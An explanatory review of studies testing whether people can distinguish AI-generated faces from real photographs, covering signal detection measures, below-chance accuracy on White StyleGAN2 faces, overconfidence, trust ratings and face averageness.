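# Can People Tell AI-Generated Faces from Photographs of Real Faces?

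## How the tests work and how their scores should be read

Most people without training cannot reliably tell a photograph of a real face from a good synthetic face, which is an image made by an AI generator, usually of a person who does not exist. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) describes the best-known test, in which 315 people judged 48.2% of the faces correctly, slightly below the 50% that guessing would give. People often do worse than guessing on White faces because they judge more of the synthetic faces than of the real ones to be real. In a later test that mixed faces from older and newer kinds of generator, people averaged 58.4%, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

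Researchers began studying the question around 2020, when anyone could get an AI-generated face for free by reloading thispersondoesnotexist.com. Nightingale and Farid recount that before the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old used the site's picture of a middle-aged man to invent a candidate for Congress and got Twitter to verify the candidate's account. How much danger a score like 48.2% indicates depends on how the researchers asked the question and which pictures they chose.

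### How a generator makes a face

The synthetic faces in most of these tests come from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or real. Whenever the discriminator correctly identifies a generated image, training adjusts the generator to make its next images harder to detect. Training also corrects the discriminator when it makes mistakes. After millions of images, the generator can produce a plausible face in one pass. Farid's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* simplifies this process by describing a generator that starts from random pixels and improves a single picture until the discriminator can no longer tell it is generated. The GANs that matter most here are Nvidia's StyleGAN and its successors, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3.

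To train a diffusion model, software adds more and more random noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process without a discriminator. To make a new face, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt. Adobe Firefly, which generated the diffusion faces in several of the studies below, is a diffusion model. Ivory and Nightingale, in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, note that diffusion models tend to cover the variety of their training pictures more evenly than GANs, which tend to produce a narrower range.

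Which faces a GAN can render well depends on its training photographs. Nvidia's researchers trained StyleGAN on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr that software had aligned and cropped to a common frame. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) paid annotators to label the faces in a random 1,000 of these photographs, and 69% were labelled White, 4% Black and 27% neither. For the supplement to *AI Hyperrealism*, two psychologists coded another 1,046 and also classified 69% as White. In the article, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) argue that this imbalance may bias StyleGAN2 toward the statistical regularities of White faces, making its White faces look especially realistic.

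There is some direct evidence that the racial mix of a generator's training photographs affects how real its Black and White faces look. Maluleke and colleagues trained a variant of StyleGAN2 on three sets of 12,000 photographs (80% Black and 20% White, an even split, and the reverse) and asked annotators which of two images was more likely to be fake. After a correction for how many White faces each generator made, 71% of the ten White faces ranked least likely to be fake came from the generator trained mostly on White faces, and none came from the one trained mostly on Black faces. For Black faces, the generator trained mostly on Black faces supplied 49% of the top ten. Ten faces is a tiny sample, though, and the differences had nearly disappeared in the top 500. When annotators judged single images as real or fake, their answers showed no clear relationship with the racial mix of the training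 photographs.

The same annotators also preferred *real* photographs of White people to real photographs of Black people 55.2% of the time. That cannot explain a difference among White faces from different generators, but it complicates any comparison between White and Black synthetic faces. A common setting called truncation adds to the racial imbalance in generators' output. It keeps faces close to the generator's average face, which makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. At a strong setting, the share of Black faces from an FFHQ-trained generator fell from 4% to zero.

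### One face at a time, or a pair

Most studies show one face at a time and ask whether it is real or synthetic. *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes the test behind the 48.2% figure. Participants saw a few labeled examples of each kind, then classified 128 faces with no time limit. Nobody told participants that half the faces were real. Later studies differ mainly in timing. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) allowed ten seconds per face, and *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) showed each face for 2.75 seconds.

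In this format, someone who tends to trust pictures will miss many synthetic faces whatever they look like. The test probably weakens that tendency, since participants know that some of the faces are fake. Ivory and colleagues suspect that people outside the laboratory, who get no such warning, judge faces to be real more often and catch fewer fakes than the experiments suggest.

The other format shows a real and a synthetic face together, and the participant has to pick the synthetic one. *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021) was an early attempt to test whether people can tell the two apart when they see them together. Gray and colleagues ran both formats, with different participants in each, and paired faces of the same apparent gender and ethnicity. Because every pair contains one synthetic face and the participant must choose, a general tendency to answer "real"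 can't affect the score. Some people may favor the left or right side of the screen, but random placement keeps this from raising or lowering their scores on average. The drawback is that pairs are less realistic, since a person looking at a suspicious profile has no matching genuine photograph beside it.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

Accuracy is the share of all faces, real and synthetic, that a person judges correctly. Two other figures tell more. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of synthetic faces that the person calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate is the share of real faces that the person wrongly calls synthetic. From these two, researchers calculate sensitivity (d′, "d-prime") and response bias (C, the "criterion"):

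d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

C = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

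The formulas come from signal detection theory, which assumes that every face gives the viewer some degree of impression that it is artificial, and that the viewer answers "synthetic" when this impression passes a personal cut-off. d′ is the distance between the average impressions from synthetic and real faces. C is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive C means the cut-off is above the midpoint, so the viewer needs a stronger impression of artificiality to answer "synthetic".

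An invented volunteer sees 100 synthetic and 100 real faces, and calls 30 of the synthetic faces and 45 of the real ones synthetic. The volunteer is right about 30 synthetic and 55 real faces, or 85 out of 200, which is an accuracy of 42.5%. Since z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.45) about −0.13, d′ is about −0.40 and C about 0.33. The table compares this volunteer with three others.

| Invented volunteer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | C |
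|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer above | 30% | 45% | 42.5% | −0.40 | 0.33 |
| The same person, every answer reversed | 70% | 55% | 57.5% | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Calls 90% of both kinds real | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 1.28 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last two volunteers have the same accuracy but answer differently. The trusting one mistakes 90 of 100 fakes for real faces and seldom calls a real face fake. The coin-tosser calls half the fakes and half the real faces fake. Both have a d′ of zero because neither can tell the faces apart, but their C values differ because the trusting volunteer answers "real" more often. Accuracy also depends on the mix of faces. If only five faces in 100 were synthetic, the trusting volunteer would score 86%, still with a d′ of zero.

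An average of 50% over many people or many pictures is even harder to interpret. Half the group might score 70% and the other half 30%. Or some pictures might be easy and others misleading, as happened in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), where the overall detection rate was about 52%, but the rate was 94% for ProGAN, an older GAN, and 25% for StyleGAN2.

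A person who sees no difference between the two kinds of face can score below 50% only by luck. (A pure guesser scores 42.5% or lower on 200 faces about one time in fifty.) When a group averages a d′ clearly below zero, its members are detecting some difference between the synthetic and the real faces but attaching the wrong label to it. Miller and colleagues describe such people as discriminating "in the wrong direction". As the second row of the table shows, the first volunteer would beat chance by reversing every answer.

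For pairs, researchers calculate d′ from the share a person gets right, using d′ = √2 × z(share correct). The √2 accounts for the person having evidence from two faces instead of one. Our volunteer with a d′ of −0.40 should pick the synthetic face in only about 39% of pairs, because someone who misreads the signs does slightly worse when seeing both faces than when seeing one.

Published figures need some care because the same term can mean different things. Gray and colleagues use "accuracy" for the detection rate in their single-face test and for the share of correct choices in their pair test, so their remark that accuracy was somewhat higher with pairs (42% against about 30% for ordinary participants) compares two different measures. Ivory and colleagues count a real face called real as a hit. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of C, so a negative value in their paper means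 a leaning toward "real".

### The faces behind much of the evidence

Nightingale and Farid used a set of 800 pictures that later researchers have often reused. Half are StyleGAN2 faces, with 50 for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Black, East Asian, South Asian and White). They checked these by hand and removed those with obvious flaws. To match each with a real face, they used a neural network that reduces a face to a short numerical description, and searched FFHQ for the photographs with the closest descriptions. They then picked one of these by hand, avoiding busy backgrounds and pictures with other people in them.

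If the faces were not matched, the synthetic ones might be younger or smile more, and participants could score well without noticing anything artificial. The common source also makes eye position less useful as a clue. Farid points out that StyleGAN puts the eyes at the same position in every picture, which can reveal a fake profile on a social network, but the FFHQ photographs used in these tests have the same alignment.

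Miller and colleagues took their 200 White faces, 100 synthetic and 100 real, from this set. The Lancaster study with the 58.4% average used the full 800 and added 400 Firefly faces, and Ivory and Nightingale then analyzed all 1,200 again. Ivory and colleagues used 20 of the real faces. These studies therefore tested different people on many of the same pictures. If the White StyleGAN2 faces in the set happen to be unusually convincing, every study that uses them will overstate how convincing such faces are. Miller and colleagues repeated their main comparison with faces instead of participants as the unit of analysis, and the gap remained. That addresses the risk that a few odd pictures distorted the average, but not the risk of bias in how the whole set was chosen. The StyleGAN3 images that Gray and colleagues selected are a more independent check, although the real faces in their study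 also come from FFHQ.

Removing flawed images can change scores considerably. Suppose that 30 of every 100 faces from a generator have a visible rendering artifact, such as a front tooth in the very middle of the mouth or hair that joins the forehead oddly, and that people catch 90% of those faces and 35% of the clean ones. They then catch 51.5% of the full set. If they call 45% of real faces synthetic whether or not the test includes the flawed images, removing those images lowers d′ from 0.16, slightly better than chance, to −0.26, clearly worse than chance, even though the people and the generator are the same.

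Miller and colleagues argue that screened images resemble what appears online because the people who use these faces screen them too. A fraudster needs one good profile picture and can discard a hundred bad ones. This seems right for deliberate deception, but scores from screened images describe a generator's better output. Measuring how convincing its *typical* face is requires an unscreened sample. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* uses one, *Selection from FFHQ & StyleGAN2:FFHQ*, with 50 real and 50 synthetic test faces drawn at random.

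Researchers also discard synthetic faces that look wrong, but they don't discard photographs of real people who look slightly computer-generated. That alone could push scores below 50%, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Nightingale and Farid applied the same check to faces from every racial group, yet Miller and colleagues found below-chance scores in that data only for White faces.

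## How well untrained people do: experiments that ask "real or synthetic?"

Scores below chance are a recent development. In 2017, Mader, Banks and Farid found that untrained volunteers could recognize about 80% of computer-generated portraits, which digital artists edited by hand at the time. In *More Real than Real* (2021), Lago, Pasquini and colleagues compared that result with how people did on GAN faces in 2020.

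They ran their test online from July to November of that year. The 630 participants were mostly young Europeans whom the researchers reached through their own contacts. The researchers excluded 30 who seemed inattentive, leaving 600. Each person saw 15 photographs and 15 synthetic faces, all White, for three seconds each. The synthetic faces came in equal numbers from ProGAN (2017), StyleGAN (2018) and StyleGAN2 (2019). Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This image is synthetic" from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 1 to 3 as "real" and 5 to 7 as "synthetic".

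Participants recognized 80% of the ProGAN faces as synthetic but only 26% of the StyleGAN2 faces. They judged 68% of the StyleGAN2 faces to be real, against 52% of the photographs. Sensitivity (d′) dropped from 1.32 for ProGAN to 0.02 for StyleGAN and −0.68 for StyleGAN2. Miller and colleagues later used the name AI hyperrealism for this effect, in which people judge some synthetic faces real more often than they judge photographs real. At least 40% of viewers judged even the least convincing StyleGAN2 face to be real, so a few unusually convincing images can't explain the effect. Almost no viewers judged certain photographs to be real.

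Later tests without the older generators found gaps of about the same size, so mixing old and new generators is probably not the main cause of the gap. Mixing them may still have exaggerated it, because a clean StyleGAN2 face may look better after a ProGAN face with mismatched eyes than it would on its own.

The mixture matters more for what participants said about their methods. Among those who explained their strategy and got at least 70% right, two-thirds mentioned the background and nearly half mentioned hair. Among those at or below chance, only about one in seven mentioned either, and most described the face itself. But StyleGAN often left visible blobs in the background, so looking there helped in this test and would help much less with images already screened for flaws. People who knew more about deepfakes also did better, while those who considered themselves good at remembering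 faces had no significant advantage.

### White faces and the 48.2% average

Nightingale and Farid's participants saw only StyleGAN2 faces and photographs. They scored 48.2%, but going by Lago and colleagues' results, they should have scored well below that. The main difference between the studies seems to be that Lago and colleagues used only White faces, while three-quarters of Nightingale and Farid's faces were Black, East Asian or South Asian.

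Nightingale and Farid noticed that participants made the most errors on White faces, especially men's, but did not pursue it. Miller and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, separating the White faces from the rest. Participants had judged 69.5% of the synthetic White faces to be real, but only 52.2% of the photographs of White people. For the other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

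The overall average conceals this almost completely. For White faces, participants were right about 30.5% of the synthetic ones and 52.2% of the photographs, which makes an accuracy of about 41%. For all other faces it was about 50%. With one White face in four, the two figures average out at 48%, which looks like guessing. On White faces, though, the average d′ was −0.59, well below what guessing would give. (Miller and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and then averaged, so their figures differ somewhat from what the formula gives for the group's average rates.)

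Participants accepted the White and non-White photographs as real about equally often, so the difference was in the synthetic faces. Annotators in Maluleke and colleagues' study preferred real photographs of White people, but that preference doesn't explain much of the difference here.

Miller and colleagues then repeated the test on new people, using only the White faces. Each of 124 White US residents aged 18 to 50 judged 50 synthetic faces and 50 photographs, without a time limit. They judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be real, with an average d′ of −0.49. Four of the five faces that people most often took for human were synthetic, and 93% of those who saw the top one judged it human. Four of the five faces that people most often took for AI were photographs.

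This second experiment confirms the effect for White faces, but it can't confirm the difference between races because it included only White faces. The evidence for that difference is one reanalysis of one set of StyleGAN2 images, and the reanalysis combines three racial groups. An effect in one of those groups could disappear in the average, just as the effect for White faces did.

Another limit is that Miller and colleagues recruited only White people, because viewers may judge humanness differently in people of other races and tend to be better with faces of their own race. They also excluded 81 people, 36 of them for reporting a condition that can affect face tasks. No one has tested whether Black or Asian viewers are equally fooled by White synthetic faces. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *When fakes feel real* that viewers' long experience with faces of their own race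 might make a very typical synthetic face even more convincing, or might make small errors easier to notice.

Washburn and colleagues provide a check on the images, because they generated their own StyleGAN2 faces instead of reusing Nightingale and Farid's. They picked the best from a much larger pool, replaced all backgrounds with gray, and showed 40 synthetic faces and 40 photographs to each of 147 people in a brain scanner. On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), adults aged 18 to 37 gave the synthetic faces an average of 0.43 and the photographs 0.18. Adults aged 60 to 89 gave them 1.28 and 0.17. Both groups rated the synthetic faces as more real than the photographs, but the gap was more than four times as large among the older adults. The two groups rated the photographs almost the same, so a general tendency among older adults to believe pictures doesn't explain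 the larger gap.

### Confidence

Miller and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after every answer, because someone who mistakes a synthetic face for a real one but feels unsure may still check the profile before replying. They expected people who made more errors to be less confident. This was true for photographs (a correlation of −0.24), but for synthetic faces, people who made more errors were more confident (0.39).

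They also calculated meta-d′, a measure of whether a person's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It was negative for 59% of participants, who tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. About half the participants had both a negative d′ and a negative meta-d′.

Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves most. A simpler explanation, though it is an inference, is that if a synthetic face looks more real than a photograph, the same impression produces both the wrong answer and the confidence in it. People who respond most strongly to that impression will then be wrong most often and feel most certain.

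Results for other generators fit this reading. Lago and colleagues compared confidence and accuracy across images instead of across people. Participants were more confident about the images that more of them got right when the faces came from ProGAN, whose flaws were easy to see, but about the images that more of them got wrong when the faces came from StyleGAN2. In Ivory and colleagues' test of Adobe Firefly faces, which people recognized fairly well, confidence averaged 3.83 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.51 for incorrect ones. So people are not always overconfident about synthetic faces in the way Miller and colleagues describe, though a more general overconfidence seems common. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), most people believe they can spot such faces.

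### Newer generators

StyleGAN2 is now old, and results for newer generators conflict. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 96 of the photographs from Nightingale and Farid's set and asked it to generate, for each one, a fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity with a similar background and lighting. ChatGPT analyzed each photograph and passed a description to a diffusion model. The images varied less in quality than the photographs, so the researchers adjusted each image's color, brightness, contrast and blur by hand to resemble its counterpart, but did not retouch the faces.

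The 110 participants scored 43%, with a d′ of −0.50. They judged 58% of the photographs to be real, which implies that they also judged about 72% of the synthetic faces to be real, a gap of 14 percentage points. Kramer and colleagues do not break this down by race, but only a quarter of the faces were White. If White faces alone produced the overall gap, the gap for those faces would have to be about 56 points. That seems unlikely, so hyperrealism with this generator probably extends to faces of other races.

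Kramer and colleagues compared their participants' judgments of 96 photographs with those of Nightingale and Farid's participants, who had judged the same photographs. The ones that looked fake to one group tended to look fake to the other (a correlation of 0.66), so some real people apparently look artificial in photographs.

Three further experiments used famous faces, mostly those of Hollywood actors. A synthetic image of a celebrity has to look like that person as well as like a photograph, which should make errors easier to catch. When 115 people judged one named celebrity at a time, they scored 52%, no better than chance. Knowing a celebrity's face well helped them recognize genuine photographs as real. Their accuracy, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model, rose from 59% for the least familiar celebrities to 79% for the most familiar. Familiarity did not help with synthetic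 images, for which estimated accuracy was 34% for the least familiar celebrities and 29% for the most familiar. Perhaps people who know a face well have seen it look so many different ways that they also accept a synthetic version.

Reference photographs helped more. In the next experiment, 127 people saw each image between two photographs of the same celebrity, both labeled as real. Accuracy rose to 58%, and the estimated detection rate for synthetic images went from 32% to 56%. Genuine pictures online don't carry such labels, so Kramer and colleagues removed them and asked 120 new people which of the three images was synthetic, if any. Participants answered correctly 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers. When one of the images was synthetic, they picked it out only a third of the time.

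In the experiment described in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, 169 people judged 96 faces each and found the Firefly faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 faces, as Farid, one of the researchers, had suspected before any formal study. Their 58.4% average is hard to compare with a 50% baseline because two-thirds of the full set is synthetic. If each participant's 96 faces had the same proportions, someone who answered "synthetic" every time would have scored 67%.

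In *AI Synthesised Faces*, McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025) report preliminary results from a follow-up that used both kinds of synthetic face. Untrained participants scored 55.0%, slightly better than chance, with a d′ of 0.26 and almost no bias toward either answer.

Ivory and colleagues tested Firefly faces without any GAN faces. Their 172 participants did better still, with an accuracy of 65.5% and a d′ of 0.85. They judged about 74% of the photographs and 43% of the synthetic faces to be real, so there was no hyperrealism.

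Not every test of White faces shows hyperrealism, either. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) compared White faces from the website Generated Photos with studio photographs, all shown in gray and cropped to an oval that left out the hair. The 54 participants classified about 65% of each kind correctly and did not favor either answer. However, they had already seen the same faces in two earlier tasks, so they had more time to notice oddities than participants in the other studies.

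### Why the results conflict

The table compares the experiments. The figure for ChatGPT faces judged real is calculated from the accuracy on photographs and the overall accuracy.

| Experiment | Synthetic faces | Photographs | Synthetic faces judged real | Photographs judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lago and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White | FFHQ | 68% | 52% |
| Miller and colleagues, new test | StyleGAN2, White | FFHQ | 66% | 51% |
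| Kramer and colleagues, first test | ChatGPT, four racial groups | FFHQ | about 72% | 58% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly, four racial groups | FFHQ | 43% | 74% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos, White | Studio | 35% | 65% |

One possible reason is how closely the synthetic images matched the photographs in style, such as lighting, framing and camera quality. Nvidia trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, so its images automatically share the style of the photographs in these tests. Kramer and colleagues matched the style by hand. Adobe, however, trained Firefly on stock and openly licensed images, and Ivory and colleagues matched its faces to the FFHQ photographs only by gender and ethnicity. Participants may have noticed that the Firefly images looked like stock photography and the FFHQ photographs like snapshots. Consistent with this, participants who said they relied more on the smoothness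 of the skin were more accurate, and two-thirds of Sulimani and colleagues' participants mentioned skin texture or other surface details.

The other obvious possibility is that ChatGPT's image model draws better faces than the version of Firefly that the researchers used. None of these experiments can separate the two explanations, because none varied the generator and the matching independently. Kramer and colleagues could do part of this by showing people the ChatGPT faces they already have from before the adjustments.

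Differences between the participants could also contribute. Ivory and colleagues tested people aged 18 to 30, more than half of them Black, while everyone in Miller and colleagues' new test was White. Age clearly mattered in Washburn and colleagues' study. But the same 169 people judged both the Firefly and StyleGAN2 faces, so differences between participants can't explain the difference between those results. Practice may have helped a little in Ivory and colleagues' test, which began with eight labeled faces and a few practice trials with feedback.

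A much larger experiment suggests that a single accuracy figure for diffusion models would mean little. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected about 750,000 judgments from 50,444 people on images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The images ranged from close-up portraits to candid groups. Accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, how long people saw the image, what kind of flaws it contained and whether a person had selected it.

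### What the judgment task cannot measure

The warning participants get probably raises their scores, and they also see a far higher share of synthetic faces than most people are likely to meet online. In Ivory and colleagues' test, people caught 57% of the synthetic faces and wrongly flagged 26% of the photographs. Suppose that one in 100 profile pictures on a network is synthetic and that people answer the same way there. Among 10,000 profiles, they would catch 57 of the 100 synthetic faces and wrongly suspect about 2,600 real people, so roughly 98% of their suspicions would be mistaken. People who seldom meet a fake would presumably become slower to suspect one, so they would wrongly suspect fewer real people but miss more fakes.

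The faces in these tests also come with no name, message or posting history. Such details could help people spot a fake, for example when a supposed local teacher has no other photographs and an account that is two days old. They could also make detection harder, since a friendly message can distract from the picture. Size may matter too. Lago and colleagues showed faces ten centimeters wide, while a profile picture on a phone may be smaller than a fingernail and hide flaws that are visible in the laboratory. A more realistic test would mix a few synthetic pictures into ordinary profiles, give participants an unrelated task such as choosing whom to hire, and count how many became suspicious without a warning.

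## Why synthetic faces look real and trustworthy: rating studies

People may be wrong about what made a face look real to them, so rating studies investigate this indirectly. Volunteers rate each face for a quality such as trustworthiness or symmetry, often without knowing that some are synthetic. Researchers then compare the ratings of synthetic faces and photographs, and check whether the ratings predict how often other people judge a face to be real.

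### Trust

In *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 223 people to rate the trustworthiness of 128 faces each, from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). StyleGAN2 faces averaged 4.82 and photographs 4.48. In the second experiment of *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, new participants rated 96 faces each on the same scale. Photographs averaged 4.03, StyleGAN2 faces 4.36 and Adobe Firefly faces 4.70, according to Lancaster University. The gap between StyleGAN2 faces and photographs was almost the same in both experiments, but the experiments also used almost the same images, and a different set of StyleGAN2 faces might not be rated as highly.

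These differences are small. A gap of 0.34 is equivalent to each person rating one in every three synthetic faces a point higher. For the Firefly faces, the gap is equivalent to two in every three. In Nightingale and Farid's study, ratings differed more between women's faces (4.94) and men's (4.36) than between synthetic and real ones.

Participants in these experiments didn't have to lend money or accept a friend request, so the ratings don't measure how many more people a synthetic face would deceive. A face probably matters less when people have other information. In *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults* (2025), for example, both young and older adults rated faces as less trustworthy when the researchers had associated them with a scam. But a fraudster who contacts thousands of people could profit from a small advantage.

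The advantage also isn't universal. In the same experiment, young adults rated artificial faces as less trustworthy than real ones, and older adults rated the two about equally.

People found the Firefly faces less realistic than StyleGAN2 faces but trusted them more. Alexis McGuire, who led the research, suggests that different psychological mechanisms may produce the two judgments. Attractiveness could be part of the reason, if it makes a face seem more trustworthy but less real. Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, found that people judged attractive faces to be real less often, while a face's rated trustworthiness made no clear difference. Sulimani and colleagues' participants could tell synthetic faces from photographs fairly well, and they also found the synthetic ones much more attractive (4.58 against 3.55 out of 7).

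Another possibility is that the Firefly faces smile more, as people in stock photographs tend to. Smiling probably doesn't explain the trust in StyleGAN2 faces, though. Miller and colleagues had people rate the White faces from that set for happiness, and the synthetic ones scored slightly lower than the photographs.

### Following a stranger's estimate

Tucciarelli and colleagues, who also tested whether people act on their impressions of a face, used the 50 most realistic of 100 synthetic faces and the 50 most realistic of 100 photographs, as rated by two groups of four volunteers. When 106 people judged which of these faces were real, the average d′ was −0.13, much closer to zero than the −0.49 in Miller and colleagues' test. Screening only the synthetic faces, as most studies do, may therefore account for some of the hyperrealism, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

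Three months later, just over 50 of the same people saw each face again for three seconds. After each face, they saw a cloud of letters, always 200, and a number that was supposedly the pictured person's estimate of how many there were. Participants then gave their own estimates and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers had told them that the real people had tried hard to estimate correctly, while an algorithm had picked the synthetic faces' numbers at random.

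People followed the estimates of synthetic and real faces equally closely. In an unplanned analysis, their answers were about 8% closer to the estimates of faces they had judged to be real, whether or not those faces were real. This is weak evidence of spontaneous trust, because anyone who obeyed the instructions would pay more attention to faces that seemed real.

The next study changed the instructions and recruited 232 new people. Half of them learned at the start that some faces were synthetic and that such faces can serve malicious purposes, such as fake profiles. The other half learned this only after the estimation task. The group informed at the start followed the estimates attributed to the faces less closely. The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person informed at the start would be less trusting about 59% of the time. The comparison includes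 estimates attributed to real people, so the information may have reduced trust in them too. The warning about misuse could also have had its own effect.

Informed participants were more likely to copy the estimate attributed to a face exactly when they judged the face to be real, while uninformed participants were more likely to do so when the face looked trustworthy. Perhaps a trustworthy look matters most when people have no reason to wonder whether the person exists.

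### Face-space and average faces

A common explanation for why synthetic faces look both real and trustworthy is that they are unusually average. This idea comes from face-space theory, in which each face is a point in a space with many dimensions. The theory doesn't specify the dimensions, but one might be the width of the nose. The average face is at the center, most faces cluster around it, and distinctive faces lie further out, with few others nearby. An average face is therefore easy to confuse with others and hard to remember, but it seems familiar and tends to be attractive.

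Miller and colleagues reasoned that a generator tends to reproduce the most common features in its training photographs, so its faces should be closer to average than real ones. They expected this effect to be strongest for White faces, which make up most of those photographs. Nightingale and Farid suggest that averageness also explains why their participants rated synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones, because people tend to trust average faces.

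### Which qualities misled people

To test the idea, Miller and colleagues recruited 610 people to rate the same 200 White faces that had produced hyperrealism in their first experiment. Each person rated 100 faces on one of 14 qualities, and every face received at least 20 ratings for each quality. Four qualities came from face-space theory: distinctiveness, memorability, familiarity and attractiveness. Nine came from what participants in the first experiment said they had looked at, and the last was age. The researchers didn't tell participants that some faces were synthetic, and they excluded 44 people who guessed this.

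They then compared the average ratings with the share of people in the first experiment who judged each face to be human. Together, the 14 qualities explained 62% of the variation in those judgments. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the ten qualities most relevant here.

| Quality | Synthetic faces | Photographs | Effect on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 71 | 50 | Misled people |
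| Familiar | 31 | 22 | Misled people |
| Memorable | 44 | 55 | Misled people |
| Attractive | 57 | 42 | Helped |
| Symmetrical | 67 | 51 | Helped |
| Consistent lighting | 63 | 47 | Helped |
| Distinctive | 40 | 53 | Informative but unused |
| Image quality | 73 | 62 | Informative but unused |
| Expressive | 48 | 56 | Informative but unused |
| Smooth-skinned | 65 | 61 | Used but uninformative |

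The last column comes mainly from a lens model, which measures separately how much a quality differs between the two kinds of face and how much people rely on it. Proportions had by far the largest effect. Photographs scored much lower than synthetic faces for being well proportioned (−0.81 on a standardized scale), and people were more likely to judge well-proportioned faces human (0.58). Multiplying the two gives −0.47, and a negative result means the quality made synthetic faces seem more human than photographs. Attractiveness had the opposite effect, because synthetic faces were more attractive but people were less likely to judge attractive faces human, which helped them answer correctly.

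The misleading qualities add up to −0.67 and the helpful ones to 0.37. Synthetic faces were less distinctive, as face-space theory had suggested, but this had almost no effect on people's answers once the model accounted for the other qualities. Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, may make better use of distinctiveness, according to *Too good to be true* by Dunn, White and colleagues. People were much less likely to judge smooth-skinned faces human, but synthetic faces did not have reliably smoother skin than real faces.

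The 14 qualities in the model leave about half of the total effect unexplained (−0.22 of −0.41), so the explanation is less complete than Miller and colleagues suggest when they write that the qualities account for most of the hyperrealism. The method also can't prove that proportions *cause* a face to look real. People may rate a face as well proportioned because it already looks right to them. A stronger test would be to change a face's proportions slightly and see whether people's answers change.

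The ratings did contain enough information to identify most of the synthetic faces. Miller and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, to classify the faces from their average ratings alone. It classified 188 of the 200 correctly, or 94%, when tested on faces left out of its training. The program had two advantages over the participants, because it was trained with the right answers and used ratings averaged over 20 or more people. Still, the result shows that people can see the relevant differences, even if they draw the wrong conclusions from them.

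People may be wrong about which faces they would remember, so Sulimani and colleagues tested memory directly. They showed participants pairs of faces and asked which face in each pair they had seen before. Participants recognized 73% of the synthetic faces and 67% of the photographs, which seems to contradict face-space theory. But when both faces in a pair were synthetic, participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 75% when both were photographs.

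The synthetic faces came out ahead overall because of the mixed pairs, where people leaned toward the synthetic face. They chose it 80% of the time when it was the right answer and 42% of the time when the real face was. The theory would predict that synthetic faces are easy to confuse with each other but seem familiar.

### Measured averageness

Ivory and Nightingale measured averageness directly instead of asking people for their impressions. Software located 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and adjusted for position, size and rotation. The researchers then calculated the average shape of the real faces for each combination of gender and race, and measured how far each face was from its group's average. StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces were both roughly 12% closer to the average than real faces were. The true difference may be slightly larger, because each real face contributed to the average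 it was compared with.

Ivory and Nightingale found no significant relationship between a face's averageness and how accurately people judged whether it was real, in any of 24 groups of faces split by source (three), gender (two) and race (four). If averageness made synthetic faces look real, people should have been less accurate on the more average ones. Averageness also can't explain why people found StyleGAN2 faces more realistic than Firefly faces, since the two sets were about equally average.

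But each group had only 50 faces, so a weak effect would be easy to miss. For StyleGAN2, estimated accuracy fell as averageness rose in all eight groups, by an average of about three percentage points per standard deviation. StyleGAN2 faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than photographs, so even if the effect is real, it would explain only one or two points of the 17-point hyperrealism gap that Miller and colleagues found for White faces in their reanalysis.

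This is a serious problem for the simple idea that synthetic faces look real because they are average. It matters less for the lens model, in which distinctiveness had little effect of its own on people's judgments. The two studies also measured different things. The 478 points capture a face's shape but not its skin, hair or coloring, so a face with an average shape can still stand out.

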